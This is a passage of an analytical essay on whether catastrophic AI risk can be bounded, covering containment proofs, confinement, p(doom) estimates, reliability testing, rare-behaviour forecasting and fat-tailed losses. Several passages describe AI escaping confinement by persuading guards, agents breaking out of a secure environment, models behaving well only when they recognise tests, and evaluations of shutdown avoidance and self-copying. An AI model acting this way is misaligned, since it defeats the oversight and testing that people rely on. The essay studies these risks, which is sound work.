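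The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), a research centre at the University of Cambridge, accepts the mathematics but disputes its implications. CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) points out that the theorem concerns a procedure that works for every possible program. Engineers usually want to know about one program, which they can design to be easy to check. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is predictable, for example. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement.

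Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate how hard the problem is with a puzzle that has since become a good example of this reply. The puzzle concerns "busy beavers", simple programs that write as many symbols as possible before stopping. No general procedure can identify them all. In 2021 nobody knew whether the best known program with five internal states, which stops after 47,176,870 steps, was a busy beaver. An online collaboration proved in 2024 that it was. But the best six-state program known in 2021 ran for more than $10^{36{,}534}$ steps, so a small increase in complexity can make a proof vastly harder, and modern AI models are far more complex than either program.

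The two sides also disagree about whether a superintelligence would need to run arbitrary programs. CSER argues that developers could build one that did not, because the problems people want solved are not arbitrary. Alfonseca and colleagues had already argued that the methods for proving software correct work only for restricted programs and inputs, such as those used in train scheduling. They think an AI restricted in this way could not help with epidemics or poverty. This claim about usefulness does not follow from the theorem.

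The definition of containment used in the theorem is stricter than a regulator needs. It requires a procedure to block every harmful program and allow every harmless one. A cautious inspector could instead block any program that lacked a proof of safety. If the proofs were sound, no harmful program would get through, and the theorem would imply only that some harmless ones would be blocked too. This could exclude useful AI systems, since nobody might be able to prove one safe.

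Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that approximate methods could make the rate of wrong answers arbitrarily small, though not zero. A low error rate may not be enough to bound severity. At one error per million decisions, a billion decisions would produce about 1,000 errors, and the rate doesn't indicate how harmful any of them would be.

A proof about a program's code also does not establish how the program will affect people. A programmer might prove that a program never opens a network connection, but whether its output leads a nurse to give the wrong dose depends on the nurse as well as the code. CSER accepts that AI systems may remain unpredictable in practice, and calls their unintended consequences a great potential source of risk.

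### Limits set by a system's surroundings

An analyst who cannot predict what an AI system will do may still be able to limit what it can access. Suppose a hospital uses an AI agent to order supplies, and the agent can spend the hospital's money only from a prepaid card with $10,000 on it. However clever or badly behaved the agent is, it cannot spend more than $10,000. The hospital can set this limit without listing the mistakes the agent might make.

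Such a limit is most reliable when it rests on well-understood facts. In an example Yampolskiy quotes, even an arbitrarily intelligent agent should not be able to turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reagents. Human psychology is a much weaker basis because it is complicated, and people have often found surprising ways to exploit it. It is therefore safer for the hospital to rely on the card's balance than on its staff never being talked into adding money.

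The limit covers only what the hospital has measured. If the agent spends $300 on the wrong ventilator filters, patients may die even though it stayed well within its budget. The same problem arises when a system produces information. Alfonseca and colleagues mention an earlier proposal by Yampolskiy to let a confined AI answer only yes or no. Twenty such answers convey very little information, since they can pick out only one of $2^{20}$, or about a million, possible messages. But one wrong "yes" to an engineer who asks whether a bridge is safe could kill hundreds of people.

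A system may also gain access that nobody meant to give it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had started inside an environment that was supposed to be secure, so a calculation based on their official permissions would have missed the harm. Vinge argued that confinement would fail even without a software flaw, because a system could persuade its guards to release it. He imagined a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than its captors. In about half a minute of their time, the prisoner would have a year to devise "helpful advice" that led to its release. The argument assumes that the captors act on the advice, so it applies less to a system whose output nobody uses, though such a system would be of little use to its owners.

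Limits on single systems can add up to a large total. If a million organisations each gave a copy of the same agent a payment card with a $10,000 limit, one shared fault could cost them up to $10 billion, ten times California's threshold for a catastrophe. To bound the total, an analyst would also need to know how many copies existed and whether anyone could stop them before they all reached their limits.

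Owners can also remove the limits. Vinge expected competition to favour machines with fewer restrictions because they would be more capable. The hospital might raise its agent's limit to $1 million after a few months without trouble, and any estimate based on the original card would then be out of date.

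## The argument that the probabilities cannot be justified

If nobody can limit what an AI system can do, a regulator might still hope to limit the probability of a catastrophe. Many AI researchers give a "p(doom)", their best guess at the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out that there is no scientific way to determine the odds, and that people who quote them mean different things by "doom".

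### Three ways to justify a probability

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments should not act on such figures. Their argument runs as follows:

1. A forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic by induction from past cases, by deduction from a theory or by appeal to personal judgement.
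2. No past cases are similar enough to human extinction by AI to support induction.
3. No theory describes the process well enough to support deduction.
4. Personal judgement has to draw on past cases or theory, so without either it is a guess.
5. Governments owe the public good reasons for restricting people's freedom, and a guess is not a good reason.

They accept that one-off events can have probabilities, and they don't object to forecasting as research or as an aid to private companies.

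Induction needs a reference class, a set of past events similar to the one in question. A car insurer can use accidents among drivers in the same city, and a different choice of drivers might change the estimate by 20 per cent. For AI, people have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these helps predict whether anyone will build superintelligence or lose control of it. *AI Reference Classes* (Freitas Groff, 2023) combined estimates from several classes, expressed as a risk over ten years, over 50 years or per event. But the choice of class largely determines the estimate, which will be near zero if an analyst treats AI as one more invention and high if the analyst treats it as the arrival of a more capable species.

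Deduction works in poker, where a player can calculate the odds from the contents of the deck. It also helps with asteroids, which Narayanan and Kapoor treat as an exception among existential risks. Nobody has observed an impact large enough to threaten humanity, but scientists have observed thousands of small ones and can extrapolate from the relationship between an impact's energy and its frequency. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how large an impact would darken the skies long enough to ruin agriculture. This works because an asteroid strike is purely physical, whereas the danger from AI depends on technical progress and on how people govern it.

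The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, tries the same kind of extrapolation with terrorism. Extending the trend in deaths from more than 13,000 attacks gives a 3 in a billion chance that terrorists will cause human extinction in the next 50 years. But the data cover only three orders of magnitude, and the extrapolation adds seven more. A slight bend in the curve could make the answer 1,000 times smaller. AI has caused far fewer deaths than terrorism, so a similar calculation for AI would have even less data, and that data would describe existing systems rather than the future ones people fear.

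Estimates based on judgement vary enormously. In a 2022 tournament, a high estimate from AI experts and a low one from superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records) differed by at least a factor of 100. The way a question is asked can change the answer even more. As titotal recounts, the Forecasting Research Institute asked college graduates for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median answer was 2 per cent. The institute then gave people from the same group examples of rare events, such as death by lightning, and asked for odds in the form "1 in X". The median fell 600,000-fold, to 1 in 30 million. Experts might be less swayed, but at least one of these two medians must be badly wrong.

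*AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, 2026) classifies the ways humanity might survive and uses the classification to produce rough estimates of p(doom). Breaking the question into parts makes a judgement easier to examine, because a critic can point to the part they reject, but someone still has to choose a number for each part.

Narayanan and Kapoor end their argument with a political principle that a state should not limit freedom because of "controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject". For example, a ban on releasing AI models for anyone to download would harm people who benefit from them, and those people could fairly ask for the evidence. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* complains that few journalists asked about the basis of Evan Hubinger's figure of more than 10 per cent. But the reasons this principle requires need not include a probability. A government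 could point to the Hugging Face breach and explain why it expects worse from more capable agents.

### The argument since 2024

Narayanan and Kapoor repeated their argument in 2025 in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They wrote that AI risk probabilities "lack meaningful epistemic foundations" and that nobody can reliably quantify the costs and benefits of the proposed policies either. Their 2026 essay for the same institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, does not return to the probabilities. In it, they accept that precaution is sometimes warranted but demand a stronger justification when the harm has not yet happened. In an interview with Mounk the same year, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan called existential threats a valid thing to worry about. Their *At a glance* still listed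 the 2024 essay among their foundational work in August 2026.

The 2025 essay added a category of "speculative" risks, for which further research might show that the true risk is zero. Narayanan and Kapoor put catastrophic misalignment (disaster caused by an AI system that pursues the wrong aims) in this category, but not nuclear war. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* objects to separating out such risks and then giving them low priority. The case of the asteroid YR4 supports this objection. In early 2025, astronomers gave it about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. It was always going to either hit or miss, and further measurements settled which. Until then, the estimate was a good reason to keep watching the asteroid, even though the true risk might have been zero.

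### The forecaster who never goes below 1 per cent

A good track record might be a reason to trust a forecaster who cannot explain an estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that it is not a reason to trust estimates of rare catastrophes, because the usual scoring methods hardly penalise people who overestimate small risks.

The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, so a perfect forecast scores zero and worse ones score less. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1 per cent chance to an event whose true chance is one in a million, and it does not happen. The penalty is about 0.01 on the logarithmic score and 0.0001 on the Brier score. For an ordinary forecast of 60 per cent for something that does not happen,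 the penalties are 0.92 and 0.36. These are so much larger that luck on everyday questions hides the error on rare ones.

Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters, F and G, who predict different sets of events. The true probabilities in each set are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and both forecasters know them. F always reports the true probability. G does too, but never reports less than a floor $\varepsilon$ of 1 per cent.

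The floor affects only a fraction $\varepsilon$ of G's forecasts. On those, it costs G about $\varepsilon$ per forecast on the logarithmic score and $\varepsilon^2$ on the Brier score, so the average cost over all forecasts is about $\varepsilon^2$ or $\varepsilon^3$. The random variation in an average of $N$ scores is about $\sqrt{0.1/N}$, which must be much smaller than this cost before anyone can tell that F is better. Ignoring constant factors, the number of forecasts needed is

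$$N_{\text{log}} \sim \frac{1}{\varepsilon^4} = 10^8, \qquad N_{\text{Brier}} \sim \frac{1}{\varepsilon^6} = 10^{12}$$

It would therefore take about a hundred million forecasts to expose G under the logarithmic score and about a trillion under the Brier score. A person could build an excellent record on elections and inflation while overstating the probability of one-in-a-million catastrophes by a factor of 10,000.

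These large numbers depend partly on the set-up. If F and G answered the same questions, much of the luck would cancel out, and about 100,000 forecasts would be enough under either score. An evaluator could also look at rare events separately. If a forecaster gives a 1 per cent chance to each of 300 unrelated events and none of them happens, the forecasts are probably too high, because if they were right there would be only a 5 per cent chance of that result. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore exaggerate when they call such overestimates "empirically undetectable". But a forecaster who passed this test on dam failures and plane crashes might still have no insight into AI, and a correct forecast of extinction could not be scored because nobody would be alive to do it.

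They also suspect that the logarithmic score encourages high estimates, because it imposes an infinite penalty on anyone who gives zero probability to something that then happens. A forecaster who thinks one in a million and 1 per cent are equally likely to be the right probability gets the best expected score by reporting the average, about 1 in 200. The average is also the right figure for calculating expected harm, so reporting it is not necessarily a distortion.

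### What follows from not knowing

Defenders of numerical forecasts argue that people who state probabilities as numbers can spot disagreements they would otherwise miss. Two ministers might both call a catastrophe "unlikely" when one means 20 per cent and the other means one in a million. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that people interpret numbers differently too. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, baffled experts by calling herself an optimist because her p(doom) was only 15 per cent. But people knew how much risk her optimism allowed for only because she gave a number.

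Several readers of the essay objected that if neither past cases nor theory can support an estimate of 10 per cent, they cannot support one in a million either. In Mounk's *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won't Kill Us All*, the AI expert ranks extinction by AI alongside the chance that aliens will land tomorrow, a comparison that needs evidence as much as Hubinger's figure does. Narayanan and Kapoor also make a claim about how a probability would change when they say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. They leave aside the reasons why forecasters might underestimate the danger, because they think those who want to restrict freedom must prove their case. That is a defensible rule for deciding who has to produce evidence, but it has no bearing on how large the danger is.

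Ignorance does not justify a high estimate either. *The basic argument for AI safety* holds that reasonable uncertainty should allow at least a 1 per cent chance of superintelligence within five years. The true chance may be much higher, but only evidence about AI could show that. As titotal explains, someone who knows nothing about supervolcanoes might put the chance of a huge eruption at Yellowstone in the next 50 years at 5 per cent to avoid sounding overconfident, when the scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000.

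A further reply is that a decision implies a probability even when nobody states one. Suppose a safeguard costs $1 billion and would certainly prevent a disaster costing $500 billion. A government that compares expected costs should buy it if the chance of the disaster is above 1 in 500. If it doesn't buy the safeguard, it acts as though the chance were lower. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that there is no alternative to rough expert probabilities when doing nothing is one of the options. It compares AI with the space shuttle Challenger, whose engineers warned NASA of the danger without large statistical trials. The engineers could, however, examine damaged seals from earlier flights.

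The safeguard example also shows how precise an estimate has to be. Forecasters whose estimates range from 1 to 20 per cent can all support buying the safeguard, but a range from one in a million to 10 per cent doesn't settle whether to buy it.

This reply assumes that the government compares expected costs, but some decision rules need no probabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that would help, or at least do no harm, whichever side is right about AI. They admit that some policies do not meet this test. Encouraging open models could strengthen society's defences if AI develops like earlier technologies, but could make a superintelligence harder to control. They advise governments to proceed cautiously with such policies for now. That advice is hard to defend without some view of how likely an uncontrollable superintelligence is.

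### The chance that the argument is wrong

Someone who does calculate a very low probability of catastrophe must allow for mistakes in the calculation. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, let $X$ stand for the catastrophe and $A$ for the statement that the argument behind the estimate is sound. A safety report gives only $P(X \mid A)$, the chance of the catastrophe if its own argument is sound. If $q$ is the chance that the argument is unsound (written $\neg A$), the full probability is

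$$P(X) = (1-q)\,P(X \mid A) + q\,P(X \mid \neg A)$$

Suppose a model puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a million. There is a 1 per cent chance that the model is wrong, and the chance of catastrophe is 1 per cent if it is. Then

$$P(X) = 0.99 \times 0.000001 + 0.01 \times 0.01 \approx 0.0001$$

The total is about one in ten thousand, 100 times the model's own figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of error.

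Such errors are common even in careful work. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay heats it. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test expected at most 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out a reaction. One analysis of biomedical journals estimated that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones.

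A safety study for a particle collider at Brookhaven in New York put the chance that it would destroy the Earth by creating "strange matter" below 2 in a billion per year. The argument had about 30 steps. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake would be about 0.3 per cent, over a million times the estimate. Two researchers found a flaw in the study after the collider had been running for five years. The study had treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, but observers can only find themselves on a planet that has survived. The corrected limit was lower, at one in a trillion. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist put the chance of a black-hole disaster at a later collider below $10^{-40}$, and explains that the chance of an error in such an estimate is far greater than the estimated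 chance of disaster.

The formula also restricts how low an upper limit can go. Since $P(X \mid \neg A)$ could be as high as 1,

$$P(X) \le P(X \mid A) + q$$

A model with a 1 per cent chance of being wrong therefore cannot, on its own, support a limit below 1 per cent. To go lower, an analyst has to show that disaster would be unlikely even if the model were wrong, or find a second argument that does not depend on the first. Two independent arguments that each have a 1 per cent chance of being wrong have a 1 in 10,000 chance of both being wrong. In the later collider's safety case, physicists argued that any black holes should evaporate, and separately that if dangerous ones did not, cosmic rays would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. A second AI risk model would add much less assurance if it relied on the same experts or benchmarks as the first.

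Errors can also make an estimate too high. An argument might put the chance of extinction at 90 per cent. If there is an even chance that the argument is unsound, and the risk is 5 per cent in that case, the overall estimate falls to 47.5 per cent. Ord and colleagues focus on low estimates because almost any correction to a tiny number raises it.

Narayanan and Kapoor point out that no model can supply the probability that it is wrong, so these corrections are guesses too. Ord and colleagues accept that accurate values are unlikely, and apply the formula to their own work. If their method would raise an estimate from one in a billion to one in a million, the estimate should still rise to about one in ten million even if the method has a 90 per cent chance of being mistaken. Rough guesses are therefore enough to show that a limit is too low to be credible, but not to set a reliable new one.

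### How much testing would be enough

A developer can run an AI system many times and count its failures, which a forecaster of extinction cannot do. A run of trials without a failure puts an upper limit on the likely failure rate, just as years without a biological attack put one on the likely rate of attacks. If the system has the same chance of failing in each of $n$ independent trials and never fails, a tester can be 95 per cent confident that this chance is below about $3/n$. After 1,000 trials without a failure the limit is 0.3 per cent, which would still allow up to 3,000 failures a day in a service that answers a million requests a day.

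Establishing a limit of one in a billion would take 3 billion trials without a failure, or about 95 years at one trial per second. With 10,000 copies running at once, it would take less than four days. But if each trial were a day's work for an AI agent, 10,000 copies would need about 820 years.

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, describes the same difficulty with aircraft software. If a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, testers running one copy should expect to wait over a million years for a failure, or 114 years if they run 10,000 copies.

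They also considered two shortcuts. One is to measure how quickly a program improves as programmers fix its bugs, and extrapolate. In one experiment, the failure rate fell from 98 per cent of inputs after the first fix to under 0.1 per cent after the sixth. If that trend continued, programmers would have to fix 23 bugs to make the software safe enough, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

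The other shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and let the majority decide. If each version failed independently once in a million runs, two would fail together only about three times in a trillion. But when researchers ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. A developer who uses one AI model to check another may have the same problem, especially if both were trained on similar data.

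Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* likewise calls the levels of reliability that testers can scientifically justify "relatively modest". Ashmore's *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014) is more optimistic. It argues that reliability can be quantified in at least one meaningful case, though this is unlikely to be practical in every case.

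### Forecasting rare behaviour

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to learn more from each test. If a model complies with a dangerous request once in 10,000 attempts, an ordinary test would probably record a pass. Jones and colleagues instead measure the probability that a given request will produce the bad behaviour, which they call its elicitation probability.

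They found that the highest elicitation probabilities rise in a regular way as the number of requests grows. Let $Q(n)$ be the level that only one request in $n$ exceeds. Then, for large $n$, approximately

$$-\log Q(n) = c\,n^{-k}$$

where $c$ and $k$ are constants that they estimate from the ten highest values in a small test. In an invented example, the level is $10^{-6}$ for one request in 100 and $10^{-4}$ for one in 1,000. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it shrinks by a third with each further tenfold increase, the level for one request in 100,000 will be about $10^{-1.8}$, or 1 in 60. A developer who saw no failures in 1,000 requests could therefore still expect trouble after release.

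To test the method, Jones and colleagues used an AI model to write many requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. From samples of 100 to 1,000 requests, they predicted the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. In a separate experiment, they gave a model up to 100,000 sets of background instructions, such as to act as a medical assistant. They asked it multiple-choice questions in which one answer involved seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. The table compares the method's average errors with those of a simpler method, which fits a standard curve to all the results instead of just the highest.

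| Forecast | Jones and colleagues' method | Simpler method |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability of a specific harmful answer | 1.7 orders of magnitude | 2.4 orders of magnitude |
| Chance of at least one such answer, from 1,000 test requests | 1.3 orders of magnitude | 2.5 orders of magnitude |
| Highest probability of choosing a harmful action | 5 percentage points | 12 percentage points |

For harmful answers, 72 per cent of the forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten of the true value. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts were off by much more. The method underestimated the risk 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for the simpler method. Underestimates matter because they give developers false confidence.

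The results are good enough to show a developer that a small test has missed something, but too rough to guarantee that a failure rate is below a fixed limit. Jones and colleagues checked forecasts for at most 1,000 times as many requests as they had tested. They expect the method to extend to billions, but lacked the resources to confirm this. The multiple-choice answers may also differ from what a model would do in open-ended work. The method predicts how often a behaviour will occur, but not how much harm would follow.

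### When real use differs from the tests

Both the $3/n$ rule and Jones and colleagues' method assume that the tests resemble real use. Suppose 1 per cent of real requests are of a kind that the testers never tried, and the system fails on 5 per cent of those. Its overall failure rate is at least 1 in 2,000, but the testers could run 3 billion trials without a failure and wrongly conclude that the rate was below one in a billion. Attackers make the mismatch worse because they look for weaknesses and change their approach when an attack fails. Jones and colleagues tested only requests that were not adapted to the model's answers.

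A model that recognises tests creates a more serious problem, because it may behave well only when it detects one. If a model passes 3,000 tests but recognises 99 per cent of them, only the other 30 are evidence of how it behaves when it thinks the situation is real. The upper limit on its failure rate in real situations is then about 10 per cent, rather than the 0.1 per cent it would be if all 3,000 tests counted. If the model recognised every test, the tests would set no upper limit. The tester usually doesn't know how many tests the model recognised, and so cannot tell which limit applies.

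This problem also weakens one of Narayanan and Kapoor's reasons for thinking catastrophic misalignment unlikely. In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that an AI system would have to prove reliable in minor tasks before anyone trusted it with important decisions. But a system that could tell minor tasks from important decisions might behave well only until it was given the important ones. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that leading models have already shown some deception, but regard it as an engineering problem that developers can address, partly by using AI to detect it.

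Jones and colleagues suggest applying their method continuously after release, so that the data reflect what users are currently asking. If the highest elicitation probabilities began to rise, the developer could restrict the system before a serious failure. This could work for behaviour that gradually becomes more likely across many requests, but it would give no warning of a system that behaved well until it had an opportunity to do irreversible damage.

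## What follows if the harm has no known ceiling

Even a reliable limit on how often an AI system fails would not cap the expected harm if one failure could do any amount of damage. The expected harm would then depend on how much rarer larger losses are than smaller ones.

### Power laws

Some kinds of loss thin out much more slowly than the exponential curve in the insurance calculation, and roughly follow a power law. If $m$ is the smallest loss that an analyst counts, the chance that a loss $Z$ exceeds a larger amount $z$ is

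$$P(Z > z) = \left(\frac{z}{m}\right)^{-a}$$

A smaller exponent $a$ means a heavier tail. When $a$ is 1, losses ten times larger are ten times rarer. Events that kill between 1,000 and 10,000 people then add as much to the average as events that kill between 10,000 and 100,000, and so does every further tenfold band. Because the harm has no ceiling, there are infinitely many bands, and the average is infinite. The average is also infinite when $a$ is below 1, because each band adds more than the one before. When $a$ is above 1, the contributions shrink and the average is $am/(a-1)$.

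If $a = 0.5$ and $m = 50$ deaths (the figure in California's SB 53), half of all events kill fewer than 200 people, yet the average death toll is infinite. Past averages are misleading because they tend to rise as more events are recorded. The worst of ten events typically kills about 11,000 people. The worst of 100 typically kills about a million, which alone brings the average for those 100 events to at least 10,000.

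In reality no event can kill more than the 8.2 billion people alive. If the analyst rules out anything larger than a ceiling $H$, the average for $a = 0.5$ becomes

$$E[Z] = \sqrt{mH}$$

which is about 640,000 deaths. With a ceiling of a tenth of the population, it is about 200,000. Only 0.7 per cent of events kill more than a million people, but they supply 99 per cent of the first average. A record of 100 events has about an even chance of containing none of them, and the average of such a record would be expected to be about 7,000, some 90 times too low.

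The exponent matters even more than the ceiling:

| Exponent $a$ | Median deaths | Average with a ceiling of 8.2 billion | Average with a ceiling of 820 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 200 | 640,000 | 200,000 |
| 0.7 | 135 | 34,000 | 17,000 |
| 1 | 100 | 950 | 830 |
| 1.5 | 79 | 150 | 150 |

From the bottom row to the top, the median rises 2.5-fold, while the first average rises more than 4,000-fold. An analyst can therefore learn little about the average from typical events. If the true exponent is 0.5 and the analyst estimates it from 20 events, there is about a 9 per cent chance that the estimate will be 0.7 or more. The estimated average would then be at least 19 times too low.

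Carpenter and colleagues assume in their model of AI losses that the average loss is finite, although they describe the tails as unknown. The assumption is safe for deaths because the population is finite, but a finite average can still be impossible to learn from experience. In the example with $a = 0.5$ and a ceiling of 8.2 billion, the standard deviation is about 42 million deaths. An analyst would need about 430,000 events to bring the standard error down to a tenth of the average, according to the usual formula, which Carpenter and colleagues also use.

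### Wars and epidemics

Wars and epidemics have much longer records than AI, and both appear to have exponents below 1. Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, developed a method for losses like these, which look unlimited in the data but have a physical maximum:

1. Take the world's population $H$ as the most people a war could kill.
2. Stretch the scale of losses so that this maximum moves to infinity, by replacing each loss $Z$ with $W = m - H \ln\left(\frac{H-Z}{H-m}\right)$.
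3. Fit a curve with a power-law tail to the stretched losses above a chosen threshold.
4. Convert the curve back to the original scale and calculate its average, which they call the "shadow mean".

The stretching hardly changes any loss that has occurred. With a population of 7.2 billion, the estimated 73 million deaths in the Second World War become 73.4 million. For a war that killed half of humanity, the figure would go from 3.6 billion to about 5 billion, and for one that killed everyone, it would become infinite. The stretching lets the analyst use standard tools for unlimited losses without concluding that the true average is infinite.

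Cirillo and Taleb (2020) applied the method to epidemics in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*. The war figures in the table are scaled to the 2015 population, so the figure for an ancient war is larger than its actual toll.

| | Wars | Epidemics |
|---|---|---|
| Events in the record | 565 since AD 1 | 72 since 429 BC |
| Threshold for the tail | 145,000 casualties | 200,000 deaths |
| Exponent $a$ | 0.63 | 0.62 |
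| Average of recorded events above the threshold | 17.7 million | 13.9 million |
| Shadow mean above the threshold | 36.9 million | 20.1 million |

The shadow mean is about twice the recorded average for wars and about one and a half times for epidemics. Raising the ceiling for wars from 7.2 to 9 billion people increases the shadow mean for wars by only 9 per cent, to 40.4 million. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) argues for estimating the mean indirectly, from the exponent, because an estimate of the exponent is less noisy than an average of past losses.

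Historical death tolls are often little better than guesses, so Cirillo and Taleb tested how much errors would affect their results. In each of 100,000 trials, they removed up to a tenth of the larger wars at random, and the exponent stayed below 1 in more than 99 per cent of them. For epidemics, they varied each death toll by up to 20 per cent and again found exponents consistent with an infinite average.

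These checks address errors in the records but not the choice of curve. *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"* (Corral, 2020) reanalysed the epidemic data and found a power law possible but not established. A log-normal curve, in which the logarithm of the death toll follows a bell curve, fitted about equally well, and its average is finite even without a ceiling. The two curves nearly coincide over most of the data, but the power law makes the most extreme epidemics more likely. Corral's power law also had a much smaller exponent, 0.344, for epidemics with more than about 33,000 deaths. In the earlier example with a minimum of 50 deaths and a ceiling of 8.2 billion, lowering the exponent from 0.62 to 0.344 raises the average from about 110,000 deaths to about 6.4 million.

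Cirillo and Taleb's estimate is imprecise because only 25 epidemics lie above their threshold. The usual 95 per cent range runs from about 0.4 to 1.7, which includes tails light enough to have a finite average even without a ceiling. *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* (2020) argues that a single-figure forecast makes no sense for a variable with a tail like that of pandemics, because its average is so far from what people normally observe.

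A ceiling therefore makes the average finite, but the average still depends on where the ceiling is and on the shape of the tail, which no data determine. The problem is worse for AI because no AI disasters on this scale have been recorded. An analyst can borrow a tail exponent from another kind of disaster or derive one from expert surveys. The exponent from epidemics is easiest to defend for an AI-assisted biological attack, since the disease would still spread from person to person, though an engineered virus could be deadlier than natural ones. There is much less reason to expect the damage from an escaped AI system to follow the same distribution.

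### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Economists face a further difficulty because a dollar matters more to people who have lost nearly everything. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, combined this with uncertainty about the tail in what he called the "dismal theorem". It makes three main assumptions:

1. As consumption falls towards zero, the value of one more unit of it rises without limit.
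2. The size of future losses depends on a scale factor, such as how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide. Analysts have to estimate it from a finite number of observations, and nothing they already know rules out very large values.
3. No known limit on the damage keeps consumption safely above zero.

Weitzman concludes that there is no upper limit on how much society should give up today to secure one extra unit of future consumption. He first assumes that consumption can't fall below some minimum, then shows that this amount grows without bound as the minimum approaches zero.

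The second assumption matters most. If losses follow a bell curve with a known standard deviation, a loss six standard deviations above the average has a chance of about one in a billion. If the analyst has to estimate the standard deviation from ten observations, the chance rises to roughly one in 10,000, because the sample may have understated it. Averaging over the possible standard deviations produces a distribution with power-law tails.

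To see why this leads to infinity, suppose, as an invented example, that the likelihood of consumption falling to $e^{-y}$ of its present level shrinks as $1/y^{20}$, while the value of an extra unit of consumption at that level grows as $e^{2y}$. The product of the two shrinks until $y$ reaches 10, then grows without limit. More observations would raise the exponent of 20 and move the turning point further out, but they could not remove it.

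At that turning point, consumption is about 1/22,000 of its present level, far too little to keep people alive. Weitzman derives his floor from the value that society places on its own survival, which then largely determines the answer. If $q$ is the chance of a catastrophe that ends all life and $\lambda$ is the value of survival as a multiple of consumption, his equations with a standard degree of risk aversion imply that the share of consumption worth paying to remove the risk is

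$$\frac{q\lambda}{1+q\lambda}$$

For a 0.5 per cent risk and a $\lambda$ of 1,000, Weitzman gets 83 per cent. The same formula gives 33 per cent if $\lambda$ is 100 and 98 per cent if it is 10,000. Economists estimate the value of one person's life at very roughly 100 times yearly consumption, but they have no comparable evidence for a whole civilisation.

### Nordhaus's objections

William Nordhaus, another climate economist, criticised the theorem in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009). In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), he objects that Weitzman's first assumption has absurd consequences. If zero consumption is infinitely bad, the world should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of a collision is one in $10^{1{,}000{,}000}$. In practice, societies accept tiny risks when removing them would be ruinously expensive.

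Nordhaus also argues that the theorem applies only if the tail is very heavy. In his simplified version, the infinite result requires risk aversion greater than one plus the tail's exponent. He estimated the exponent from ten-year falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007, and got about 4.2 for all large falls and 2.4 for the very worst. With an exponent of 3, risk aversion would have to be at least 4, which is higher than economists normally find.

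This evidence is weaker than it looks because the countries in the sample could still trade with the rest of the world or receive help from it, and none of the falls was a global collapse. Using them as a guide to a global collapse repeats the Lucretius problem, the mistake of assuming that the worst event seen so far is the worst possible. The tail was also heavier among the worst cases, although the most extreme of those all came from Liberia.

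A third objection is that scientists can bound the uncertain scale factor. Nordhaus uses 400,000 years of ice-core data to calculate that doubling carbon dioxide would warm the planet by at most about 12°C. That much warming would be terrible, but a firm limit on warming is enough to block the theorem's infinite result.

He also points out that the theorem does not include policies. If no available policy could stop the worst asteroids, they should not affect the choice between policies, however much they add to the expected loss.

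Weitzman (2009), in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, accepts that an economist can easily remove the infinity by trimming the tail or limiting how bad the worst outcome can be. But the result is then an arbitrarily large number that depends on how the economist removed the infinity. Nordhaus's limit on warming, for example, leaves open how much damage 12°C would do. Weitzman also notes that Nordhaus uses the same kind of utility function in his own models. Weitzman argues persuasively that the result is sensitive to these choices, but he gives up the claim that the infinite result describes any real decision.

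### From climate to AI

Both economists mention AI only in passing. Weitzman lists "runaway computer systems" among disasters that might be comparable with climate change, and Nordhaus names "robotic enslavement" as a possible tail event.

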